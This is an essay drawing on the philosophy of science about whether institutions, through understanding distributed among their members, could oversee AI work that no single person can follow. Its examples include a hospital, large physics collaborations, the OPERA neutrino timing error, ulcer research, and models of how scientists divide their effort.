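# Can institutions understand AI systems that no single person can?

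## What it means for a group to understand something

A group collectively understands something when each member understands part of it and can draw on the others, though none understands the whole. Hospitals, airlines and large laboratories seem to work this way. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether groups can believe or know things, but most of their work on group understanding dates from the past ten years. They still disagree about whether groups can literally understand anything.

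The question matters in practice because people who worry about what AI systems do generally want someone responsible, such as an engineer, a reviewer or an official, to check the work. Oversight in this sense means being able to notice that an AI system's work is wrong or harmful, find out why, and have it corrected or stopped. A person who understands the work and has the authority can do all of that, but AI systems may come to do work that no person can follow from end to end. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues from the deliberately strong supposition that AI does the main work of science better than human researchers do, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort. If that came true, it might be impossible for any one responsible person to understand the system's work.

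### The argument from institutions

There is a hopeful reply, which starts from how little any one person understands of what institutions already keep under control. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Institutions already oversee things that no individual understands.
2. They manage it through distributed understanding: different members understand different parts.
3. Nothing about an AI system more capable than any expert prevents an institution from overseeing it in the same way.
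4. So oversight of such a system could rest on distributed understanding, and no single person would have to understand its work.

Hospital staff can together oversee a patient's treatment that none of them could oversee alone. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, for a heart condition comes in with a serious infection. A cardiologist has set his warfarin dose. An infection specialist picks an antibiotic, a laboratory measures how fast his blood clots, a pharmacist checks his drugs, and nurses watch him through the night. The cardiologist could not run the laboratory and the nurses could not choose the antibiotic, but together the staff will usually notice if he gets worse, work out why, and change the treatment.

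Hospitals also appear in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), which treats institutions as intelligences that routinely outperform individual people and that people nonetheless try to control. The experiments it surveys mostly favour groups. In one from 1932, Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded far more often. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. But AI Impacts cautions that the analogy is limited, because a fence that holds people in will not hold software, and an AI system may work quite differently from a human brain.

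Premise 1 seems safe. Premise 3 is doubtful, and the hospital example does little to support it, because some human specialist can understand each part of the patient's treatment. A system that surpasses all the specialists might produce work with parts that none of them can understand. Premise 2 sounds like common sense, but it is about understanding, and an institution might conceivably manage with something less.

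### Knowing and understanding

Suppose the man starts to bleed. The antibiotic is right for his infection and the warfarin dose is right for his heart, but this antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, and together they have thinned his blood too much. The pharmacist works this out and tells the night nurse. Because the pharmacist is reliable, the nurse now knows that the antibiotic caused the bleeding. Does she understand why the man is bleeding?

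*Group Understanding* (Boyd 2019) gives a minimal account of understanding, on which a person must have a claim and the reasons for it in mind, have them right, and grasp how the reasons bear on the claim. What counts as grasping is contested. Boyd discusses one account, from the philosopher Alison Hills, on which it means being able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. The nurse can repeat what the pharmacist told her. But if she cannot say whether a different antibiotic would have caused the same problem, or what would happen if the doctors stopped the warfarin instead, she knows the cause without yet understanding it.

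Many philosophers conclude that people can pass on knowledge, but not understanding, by telling others what they know. Heidari and Mohseni share this view, holding that inquirers must grasp something themselves to understand it. Boyd notes that philosophers still dispute whether being told something can supply understanding itself or only the basis for it.

The difference matters for oversight. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains itself. If people asked it for a vaccine, they would get one and be right to use it, but nobody could say why it worked or continue the work if the oracle went away. Such knowledge is enough to act on a result, but it gives people very little help in finding out why a result was wrong. They may need that help, because a system that is accurate on familiar problems may not be accurate on new ones.

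Knowledge that rests on someone's word has another weakness, which Miller illustrates with a thought experiment in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*. Two people in two possible worlds read and believe the same 1919 newspaper headline, which reports that an eclipse has confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity. In one world the astronomers did the work properly. In the other, Arthur Eddington discarded eighteen photographic plates for no scientific reason, and the results would have favoured Newton if he had included them. (Some historians think this really happened; others dispute it.) Miller holds that only the first reader knows the theory is right, although both readers have exactly the same evidence, because the evidence that other people hold is different in each world. An overseer who relies on reports is in the same position as the readers, since the evidence behind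 a report may be flawed without the report looking any different.

It is still reasonable to trust experts. Hospitals could not run without such trust, and philosophers since John Hardwig have treated dependence on experts as a normal part of knowing things. Heidari and Mohseni accept it too, reasoning that when people rely on a human expert, somebody still has the understanding and can be questioned and held to account. So the nurse can rely on the pharmacist. It is harder to say what it means for the hospital to understand why the man is bleeding, when perhaps only two or three of its staff could explain even part of it.

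### Where a group's understanding sits

The simplest answer is that a group understands something when all or most of its members do. On this view the hospital does not understand the bleeding, because most of its staff have never heard of the patient, and premise 2 fails for nearly every sizable institution. A defender of this view could accept that and say that institutions rely on the expertise of a few people, whom everyone else trusts.

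Boyd argues that even in small groups, counting the members who understand something gives the wrong results about whether the group does. In one example, two historians each understand, to a degree, why Rome fell. One credits invading tribes and the other corruption, and both causes were in fact sufficient. Each could give a visitor a decent explanation, but the pair cannot, because each rejects the other's, so the pair does not understand why Rome fell even though both members do. The result also depends on whether we count the members who accept each reason or those who accept the whole explanation. Suppose a full explanation needs two reasons, and of three members one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second, and one accepts both. If they vote on each reason separately, both pass two to one and the group has the whole explanation, but if they vote on the whole explanation at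 once, it fails one to two.

A second family of views treats the group as an agent in its own right. In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) takes understanding something to be having enough of the right abilities, whatever goes on inside. The understanding belongs to the group itself if treating it as a single agent, with beliefs, aims and methods, explains or predicts what it does, and if describing its members gives no comparably simple explanation. He tests this on imaginary groups that sit the same exam. In one class, each person adds their own answers, and the result is too jumbled to read as the work of a single agent. Another class writes down whatever most members agree on, which gives a coherent paper, but "the class thinks" is only shorthand for what most of its members think. In the most extreme case, every inhabitant of a planet plays the part of one neuron in an expert's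 brain. The planet passes the exam, and Delarivière sees no good reason to deny that it understands the subject. He leaves open whether any real group comes close enough to qualify.

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, gives a different argument for a group-level view. On her account, to understand something is to reasonably endorse a good theory or model of it and be able to use it. She describes a team of science teachers who run an information desk on climate change. Privately, they all deny that people are warming the planet. As a team, they have studied the accepted theory, endorse it, and use it to answer students' questions. She argues that the team understands climate change and its members do not, because only the team endorses the theory. The example supports premise 2 less than it seems to, because Malfatti grants in a note that each teacher fully grasps the theory.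 The team and its members differ only in what they are committed to, whereas in the hospital the grasp itself is divided among people. She suggests that the example could be reworked so that the team can do things no teacher can do alone, and cites Boyd for how to do this.

Not everyone accepts that such cases need a group agent. Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that saying a group solved a problem requires only that several agents brought the solution about. On this view, "The hospital found the cause" would describe what the pharmacist, the laboratory and the doctors did between them, without implying that the hospital is itself a thinker.

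Oversight probably doesn't require settling that dispute, but it does require people who can tell when something has gone wrong. Even if the neuron planet as a whole understands the exam questions, its inhabitants need not have an opinion about any question, and perhaps none of them could tell if the planet began to give wrong answers.

Boyd's own account fits the proposal best. It bases group understanding on the way members depend on one another, which he compares to four friends hauling a man out of a river by a rope that none of them could hold alone. Boyd says a group grasps something when the claim and its reasons are present somewhere in the group, and when the members rely on one another to work towards the understanding, knowing that they are contributing to it and could not reach it alone. This reliance must be mutual, but in a large laboratory it may run through teams, so that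 nobody has to depend directly on everybody. If one student does the whole group project, the understanding belongs to that student rather than to the group. An office in which an AI system did all the work while the staff signed it off would seem to lack group understanding for much the same reason, whether or not AI systems can count as members of a group, which is disputed.

Boyd illustrates the point with two garages staffed by equally good specialists. In the first, mechanics know what their colleagues can do and pass cars along in order. In the second, they distrust one another, inspect cars haphazardly and keep redoing each other's checks. A car then comes in with a noise caused by its brakes and wheel alignment together. The first garage can find the cause and explain it to the owner. The second is unlikely to recognise a fault that involves two specialties, because its mechanics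 hardly talk to each other.

The second garage also repairs its cars, only more slowly, yet on Boyd's account it lacks much of the understanding the first one has. An institution's good record therefore does not prove that it understands what it handles, so premise 2 needs separate evidence in each case. The mechanics in the first garage trust each other's work, while those in the second double-check it. That may be fine for a theory of understanding, but it would be a poor lesson for overseeing AI, since a mechanic who takes a colleague's work for granted will also accept the colleague's mistakes. The second garage more plausibly does worse because its mechanics don't communicate than because they check each other's work.

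Boyd also names the main difficulty for any view of this kind, the problem of distributed grasping: it is hard to see how a group could grasp something that perhaps no member grasps. He thinks mutual reliance solves it. Heidari and Mohseni draw from him the sharper warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything, though the wording is more theirs than his. Boyd's definition does leave this gap. His specialists each grasp their own part, but the definition requires only that the reasons be present somewhere in the group, and a file on a server might satisfy that. Heidari and Mohseni close the gap by requiring that people in the group do the grasping between them, and that together they can test and dispute what they have grasped.

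### Four conditions

These arguments suggest four things an institution must get right if the proposal is to work for AI. The list is this report's own summary, and none of the sources above gives it in this form.

For a group to understand something, each part must be understood by at least one member. A hospital doesn't need one person who understands the whole treatment, but if nobody on the staff understood warfarin, trust among colleagues would not make up for it.

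The members must also integrate the parts, combining what different specialists understand so that they see faults in how the parts interact. The cardiologist and the infection specialist each made a sound choice, but together the choices caused the patient to bleed.

The checks must be independent, meaning that they don't tend to miss the same errors. A pharmacist who works only from the doctor's notes will repeat a mistake in them, while a blood test may expose it. Heidari and Mohseni add that a check on whether an AI system is accurate, or pursues human ends, cannot rely entirely on the systems being examined.

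Finally, the institution must pass its understanding on to new members before the old ones leave. It does this largely through teaching. Malfatti (2025), in *The Social Fabric of Understanding*, describes understanding as a social achievement that people usually owe to others who taught them or shared a perspective. Institutions have always lost some skills, but Heidari and Mohseni point out that when people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding it required usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers or specialists. An AI system can take over a task and leave no one with that understanding.

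## A physics experiment with 99 authors

Particle physicists divided their work among specialists long before philosophers wrote about group understanding. In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* published a three-and-a-half-page paper with 99 authors. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, used it as the main example in his argument that much of what people call knowledge rests on trust.

The team studied charmed particles, which contain a type of quark called charm and last far less than a billionth of a second. At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, they bounced laser light off a beam of electrons to make high-energy photons. They sent these into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and photographed the trails. When a photon produced a charmed particle, the picture could show a decay within a centimetre of the collision.

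William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work to Hardwig. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions shared the analysis. They examined 2.5 million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that showed charm. One group, which handled about a third of the data, needed 40 physicists and technicians and about 60 person-years. If the others worked at a similar rate, the analysis alone took around 180 person-years, which is more than four working lifetimes.

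One person could not have done the whole experiment, even with more time. The 99 authors were all experimentalists, and none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed, built and maintained the equipment. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had reached a given number in the paper. The few people who had worked most closely with the data wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about how to analyze and present the results. The meeting partly combined what the members knew, but authors who didn't know where a number came from could do little to check it.

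### The chain from A to E

Hardwig argues that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something, then B has good reasons to believe it too. This holds even if B has not looked into the matter, lacks the training to do so, and would not understand A's evidence. His main argument is that denying this leads to an absurd conclusion. People in any complex culture know far more between them than one person could check, so if beliefs based on trust were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

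Experts depend on one another in the same way, which Hardwig shows with a chain of five people. He gives only the letters, but the charm experiment can supply an illustration:

- A knows *m*: the camera is sharp enough to show very short tracks.
- B knows *n*: a certain number of photons went through the chamber.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true, so is *o*: the pictures show real charm decays.
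- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that the two together establish *p*: photons produce charm at a certain rate.
- E, who has read the paper, knows that D knows *p*.

Suppose this is the only way to find out that *p*, and that C, D and E can learn the earlier steps only from their colleagues. Does anybody know *p*? D comes closest, but D has never tested the camera or counted the photons.

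Hardwig thinks we must either say that *p* is known or give up most of science, but he leaves the reader to decide who knows it. One option is that D and E know *p* vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The other is that only the community of five knows it, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". The second option keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence, but requires accepting that the knower may not be a person.

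An overseer has practical reasons to care about the chain whichever option is right. If *p* turns out to be false, D can recheck the last inference but must go back to B and C to check what went into it, and C must go back to A. So the community can trace a fault as long as somebody at each link still understands that link and will answer questions. Replacing one of these people with an AI system might prevent the community from tracing faults, even if the system were more accurate.

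Hardwig also argues that laypeople may raise objections, but only experts are competent to decide whether those objections are any good. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee experts, because a layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to them. He makes an exception for signs that the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Such signs matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself and will discover a colleague's bias that way. If no person could test the argument, people would also lose this protection against bias.

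### Is trust a kind of evidence?

In Hardwig's view, B's reasons for trusting A show only that A is in a position to know whether *p* is true. They are not evidence for *p* itself, and the case for *p* gets no stronger when B hears about it. A chain of trust has to end with someone who has evidence for *p*.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it, arguing that a good reason to trust an expert is itself evidence for what the expert believes. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, explains why the thesis is a problem for Hardwig. Experts get many of their beliefs from other experts. If testimony is never evidence, an expert passing on a colleague's finding often has no evidence for it. But the layperson was supposed to trust the expert because the expert had evidence.

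Moretti adds an argument from probability. An expert's assertion makes it more likely that the expert has evidence, and the existence of that evidence makes the claim more likely. Support does not always carry over two steps like this, but it does if hearing the assertion would not make the claim less likely once we know whether the expert has evidence. That condition seems to hold in ordinary cases in natural science, so the assertion should raise a listener's confidence in the claim.

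Moretti concedes that Hardwig could reply by distinguishing evidence for one person from evidence for a community. This seems to me the most useful way to read the dispute. A reader who learns that 99 physicists endorse a result gains evidence about whether it is true. But the community does not gain 99 pieces of evidence, since most of the physicists relied on the same pictures and measurements.

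### Character and incentives

Hardwig's formula requires B to have good reasons for trusting A, and in a large team these can be hard to get. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that the version of the formula about knowledge is close to trivial. Nobody can know something false, so if B knows that A knows *p*, B can infer that *p* is true. Kappel thinks Hardwig had in mind a more difficult case, in which team members trust their colleagues without being able to show that those colleagues are competent and honest.

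Hardwig took up that case in a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). He argued that a belief based on testimony is only as reliable as the character of the person testifying. According to Rolin's summary in *Trust in Science*, a trustworthy witness must be honest, competent and conscientious, and must be able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Competence also depends on character, because learning a field and keeping up with it takes discipline.

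Hardwig doubted the rival view, that incentives are enough to keep scientists honest. On that view, if institutions catch fraud and punish it severely, even a selfish scientist has reason to be honest, and B needs to know only that the institutions work. On Kappel's reading, Hardwig thought that scientists who cheat are caught too rarely, and deal with the same colleagues too few times, for self-interest to keep them honest. In his words, "There are no 'people-proof' institutions", so he thought better rules might reduce the need for good character but could not remove it.

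Rolin reports further doubts from the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold. Reviewers do not check every stage of a study, and universities and journals often lack the power to punish offenders. Heavy monitoring can also backfire, since scientists who feel distrusted may stop trying to deserve trust. Rolin concludes that character and institutions each make up for some of what the other lacks, which seems right.

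Rolin describes a study of research groups by Susann Wagenknecht, who found that scientists rarely believe a colleague on trust alone. They ask questions and check whether the answers fit what they already know. This is easier in what Wagenknecht calls translucent dependence, where scientists could have done a colleague's work themselves but didn't, to save time. In opaque dependence, they lack the expertise to do it. The charm experiment must have involved both kinds.

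On Kappel's account, trust can produce knowledge even when the person trusting cannot justify that trust. The trust must tend to go to reliable sources, and it must end when there are strong signs that a source is wrong. A surrounding institution can select the sources for the person, for example by admitting only trained people to a team. The account relies on reliabilism, a disputed theory on which a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows this. Kappel's account leaves a gap for oversight, because someone still has to find out whether the institution's way of selecting sources works.

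### How a novice can judge experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone with no knowledge of a subject could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it. He thinks Hardwig was too quick to treat the layperson's trust as blind, and lists five sources of evidence a novice might have: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of the pair's competence, their interests and biases, and their past record.

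Goldman wrote about human experts. Which parts of his list would still be useful if every expert were far beyond the novice, as very capable AI systems might be far beyond everyone?

The arguments would help least, because even with human experts, a novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching the debate instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. But he warns that smooth, quick answers may show only that someone is a practised debater, and this problem gets worse as the experts become more persuasive.

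Another expert's agreement does not always add evidence, according to Goldman. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know what the guru thinks, the followers' agreement adds nothing, however many there are. Goldman uses probability theory to argue that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if, given that the first expert believes a claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Two people who ran separate experiments usually meet this condition, and so does someone who critically examined the first expert's reasons and might have rejected them. David Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he disputes Goldman's general principle, arguing that the proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A novice could still learn something from agreement among much more capable experts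 if the novice could tell that they had worked separately.

A novice who relies on credentials or other experts' ratings still needs some reason to trust whoever gives them. Interests are easier to check, because a novice can find out who pays an expert without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot. An AI system may not have a paymaster in this sense, and whatever it has instead of interests may not be recorded anywhere.

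Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they would probably survive best. They work because some claims that only experts can assess today will later be plain to anyone. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. Similarly, a car owner can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Someone who keeps being right about such things must have some expertise, even if nobody else can say what it consists of. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

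The method's limits matter more as the stakes rise. The novice has to wait to learn whether the expert was right, and by then a wrong answer may have done irreversible harm. Outsiders can never check some claims, and an expert's good record on the claims they can check is weaker evidence about the rest, especially if the expert knows which claims can be checked.

### Two detectors at CERN

Collaborations in experimental physics have grown a great deal since the charm paper. On 4 July 2012 two of them, ATLAS and CMS, announced that they had found a new particle at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. Later measurements confirmed that it was a Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. Each collaboration's paper had close to 3,000 authors.

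ATLAS and CMS built separate detectors at different points on the same accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. The detectors use different magnets and different materials for measuring photons, so a fault in one would not appear in the other. Both teams reported a particle with a mass of about 125 or 126 gigaelectronvolts, in papers published together in *Physics Letters B* that September. Both signals met the field's usual standard for a discovery, five sigma. If there were no new particle, chance would produce a signal that strong only about once in 3.5 million tries.

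This comes close to what Goldman asks of a second opinion, and an outsider can find out that there are two detectors and two teams without understanding the physics. The teams were not completely separate, though, because they used the same accelerator and much of the same theory and simulation software. An error there could have misled both.

The collaborations also reduced their dependence on each member's judgement. CMS physicists decided how to select events before looking at the new data in the region where a signal might appear, and ATLAS took similar precautions. Physicists call this blinding. Without it, even an honest analyst may keep adjusting the selection until a promising bump gets bigger. Blinding provides some of the protection that Hardwig relied on character to provide, though people still have to refrain from looking.

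Before either collaboration published a result, members who had not done the analysis questioned those who had, and the other members could then comment on the draft. Such reviewers can check the work, not just approve it, because their dependence on the analysts is mostly translucent, since they could have done much of the analysis themselves. If AI systems did an analysis that no reviewer could follow, the collaboration could hold the same meetings but learn much less from them.

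### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

A well-known mistake shows how a large collaboration finds a fault. OPERA, a detector in Italy's Gran Sasso underground laboratory, recorded neutrinos sent through about 730 kilometres of rock from CERN. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which, if true, would have contradicted special relativity. The team had spent months looking for an error, and the result had a statistical significance of about six sigma, above the usual standard for a discovery. Some members thought the paper was premature and kept their names off it.

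One suspicion was that the team had misjudged when the neutrinos left, because CERN sent them in long pulses. That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses, and 20 neutrinos again seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early, which ruled out the long pulses as the cause. But OPERA timed the new neutrinos with the same clock, so the repeat could not reveal a fault in the clock.

Physicists outside the team gave good reasons to think something was wrong, but those reasons didn't show where the mistake was. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light would lose much of their energy on the way, and ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, recorded no such loss.

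In December 2011, OPERA's own members rechecked the delays in their timing system and found a loose connection in the optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver to the detector's main clock. The signal reached the clock about 73 nanoseconds late, so the clock ran behind and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. They also found that the clock ran at slightly the wrong rate, which had partly offset the effect of the loose connection.

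OPERA's members used LVD, a third detector in the laboratory, to learn how long the fibre had been loose. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes passed through both OPERA and LVD, and the two teams compared the times each detector had recorded. They found that OPERA's times had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the members fixed the connection. In 2012 OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and a fourth detector, Borexino, all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

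Outsiders could tell that the result was probably false, but only people who knew the timing system and had access to the cable could explain why. In Hardwig's chain, the fault was at A's link, and everyone further along had reasoned from it in good faith, so even a flawless statistical analysis could give the wrong speed.

The team kept looking because hardly anyone could believe the result. By then the fibre had been loose for about three years, and if it had shifted the neutrinos' arrival to a time physicists expected, the team might well have never found the fault. People checking an AI system's work in a new area of science may not have such a strong expectation to compare its results with.

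## Stomach ulcers and how a field divides its research effort

A mistake can last much longer than OPERA's did when it fits what people already think, especially if nobody is working on an alternative. Philosophers often cite stomach ulcers as an example. For most of the twentieth century, doctors treated ulcers mainly by reducing stomach acid, although the main cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, which antibiotics can kill.

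Two bacteriologists suggested in 1875 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, at about the time others first blamed acid. As the story usually goes, both ideas had supporters until 1954, when Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. His staining method showed this kind of bacterium poorly, but the field believed him and gave up on the bacterial explanation. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

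In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacteria in samples from a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall then spent years trying to persuade their colleagues. At one point Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The story interests philosophers because everyone in it behaved sensibly, yet the field as a whole lost about thirty years. Palmer's study was large, so researchers had good reason to drop an idea it seemed to refute.

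### What ulcer researchers worked on before Palmer

Most researchers seem to have given up on bacteria as a cause of ulcers before Palmer published anything, so the usual story is probably wrong about his part in it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in detail. The search left out other languages and may have missed some papers.

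They had several reasons. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, thought ulcers came from infections around the mouth and advised surgeons to cut out the infected tissue, which proved dangerous and impractical. Surgeons also had some success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Ulcers became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which made stress look like a cause. Many researchers came to think ulcers had several causes at once, so the field was never simply choosing between acid and bacteria, but it put almost none of its effort into bacteria.

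Even if Palmer did mislead everyone, Radomski and colleagues doubt that the problem was how widely his result spread, because a widely read result also has many potential critics. Two researchers had already warned that his kind of stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. Perhaps nobody objected because so few people were still working on bacteria. If so, a field needs some people working on an unpopular idea, partly because they have the skill and the motive to check the evidence against it.

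### Kitcher's model

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a mathematical form to the question of how many people should work on an idea that most of them think is wrong. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-rays or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so all of them use X-rays, and they never find the structure.

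Kitcher supposes that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, then levels off. The community does best if each new researcher joins whichever method they would help most. Once many people are using the better method, another person adds very little to it and might add more to the worse one.

In one version of the model, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the highest probability it can reach and *k* measures how quickly the probability rises as people are added. If there are *N* researchers and two methods with ceilings *p*₁ and *p*₂, where *p*₁ is higher, the researchers should split between the methods when ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. So a split makes sense if there are many researchers, if adding people quickly improves both methods' chances, or if one method is only slightly more promising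 than the other. In a second version, a method makes little progress until a critical mass of people work on it, so a small field may do better to put everyone on one method.

An invented example shows how much a split can matter. Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between two methods. With *n* people, method A succeeds with chance 0.8*n*/(*n* + 10) and method B with chance 0.5*n*/(*n* + 10). If the two outcomes are independent, the chances are:

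| Researchers on A / B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The best split is about 67 people on A and 33 on B, but any number from 50 to 80 on A gives nearly the same result. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten people to leave A, whose departure lowers method A's chance of success by less than one percentage point. On these numbers, a field mainly needs to have some people on B, and the split doesn't have to be even or perfect.

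The example relies heavily on the two methods succeeding or failing independently. (Kitcher assumed instead that they could not both succeed, which simplifies the algebra but would not fit these ceilings, since they add up to more than one.) If both methods depended on the same doubtful assumption, and B could succeed only where A did, the 70/30 split would give a 0.70 chance of success, which is worse than putting everyone on A. The same problem arises when AI systems that share the same errors check one another's work.

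### The reward for being first

Even at the 70/30 split, a researcher who just wants to use the method more likely to succeed would leave B for A. Kitcher suggested that less high-minded motives, such as wanting credit, might serve the community better. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, developed this idea to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this practice helps spread researchers over different projects in a way that benefits society, even though it seems unfair to someone who finishes a week later.

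To see how, suppose the invented example has one prize, which goes to a randomly chosen researcher on the method that succeeds first. If both methods succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. When everyone works on A, each researcher has a 0.73 percent chance of the prize, while the first person to switch to B would have a chance of about 2.9 percent. More people will follow, and the advantage of switching shrinks as they do. Once the split reaches 70/30, everyone has the same 0.81 percent chance and nobody gains by moving. Researchers who care only about the prize have divided themselves almost exactly as a wise planner would have divided them.

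In the models of Kitcher and Strevens, researchers know how many people work on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Real researchers don't have such exact information. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, argued that the models' assumptions are unrealistic and ran simulations with weaker ones. The original results did not hold up, and under some conditions they reversed. Ulcer research seems to fit this criticism. Studying bacteria could win a Nobel Prize, but almost nobody did it because almost everybody thought the chance of success was tiny.

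Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, raises a different objection, that the argument for rewarding only the first discoverer assumes discoveries can be replicated. Many can't, and a scientist who gets no credit for coming second has little reason to repeat someone else's experiment. A reward that spreads scientists over new projects may therefore leave too few checking old results.

### When less communication helps

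The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to motivate a different model, in which researchers learn from one another's results. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of whichever of two methods looks better to them, then updates their beliefs using their own results and the other results they can see. One method works 50 percent of the time and the other 49.9 percent. In some groups everyone sees everyone's results, while in others the researchers form a ring and each sees only their own results and those of their two neighbours.

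The rings settled on the better method more often than the fully connected groups did. The better method sometimes does poorly at first by chance. In a fully connected group, everyone hears about this and abandons the method, so nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, the news travels slowly, so some people are still trying the method when its results improve.

Zollman found that stubbornness could also keep a group's research diverse. When researchers started with very firm opinions, fully connected groups did best, because nobody gave up on a method too soon and everyone eventually saw enough evidence to change their minds. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree. He concluded that a community needs diversity that lasts for a while and then ends. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*,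 likewise warn that whatever keeps researchers diverse may also delay their agreement on a good theory. One option they favour is for funding bodies to coordinate research topics, which wouldn't require anyone to keep results secret.

In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested a closely related model over a wider range of settings. They found that less communication clearly helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small experiments and two methods of nearly equal quality. On easier problems, well-connected groups were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner. Radomski and colleagues add that without the ulcer story, it is hard to name a real case in which too much communication led a field to the wrong conclusion. The models therefore give overseers of AI only weak reasons to limit what their teams tell one another. The case for keeping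 some people on a second approach is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether they share their results.

### AI and the range of topics

AI could change how scientists divide their effort even if it never made a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. The researchers trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. It picked out 310,957, or 0.75 percent. Most of these used older techniques for finding patterns in data, since modern chatbots appeared only near the end of the period.

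To measure the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. The spread was typically 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in more than 70 percent of about two hundred subfields. AI papers were concentrated where data were plentiful, and this was almost unrelated to funding priorities or a topic's earlier impact.

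Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Researchers drawn to the same popular AI result seem to pay little attention to each other's work, which makes it less likely that anyone will combine what they know.

Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier. In Strevens's account, the hope of credit sends researchers towards neglected projects, but here it may be concentrating them on the same projects. Teams that used AI also had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams, so they may be training fewer people to take over.

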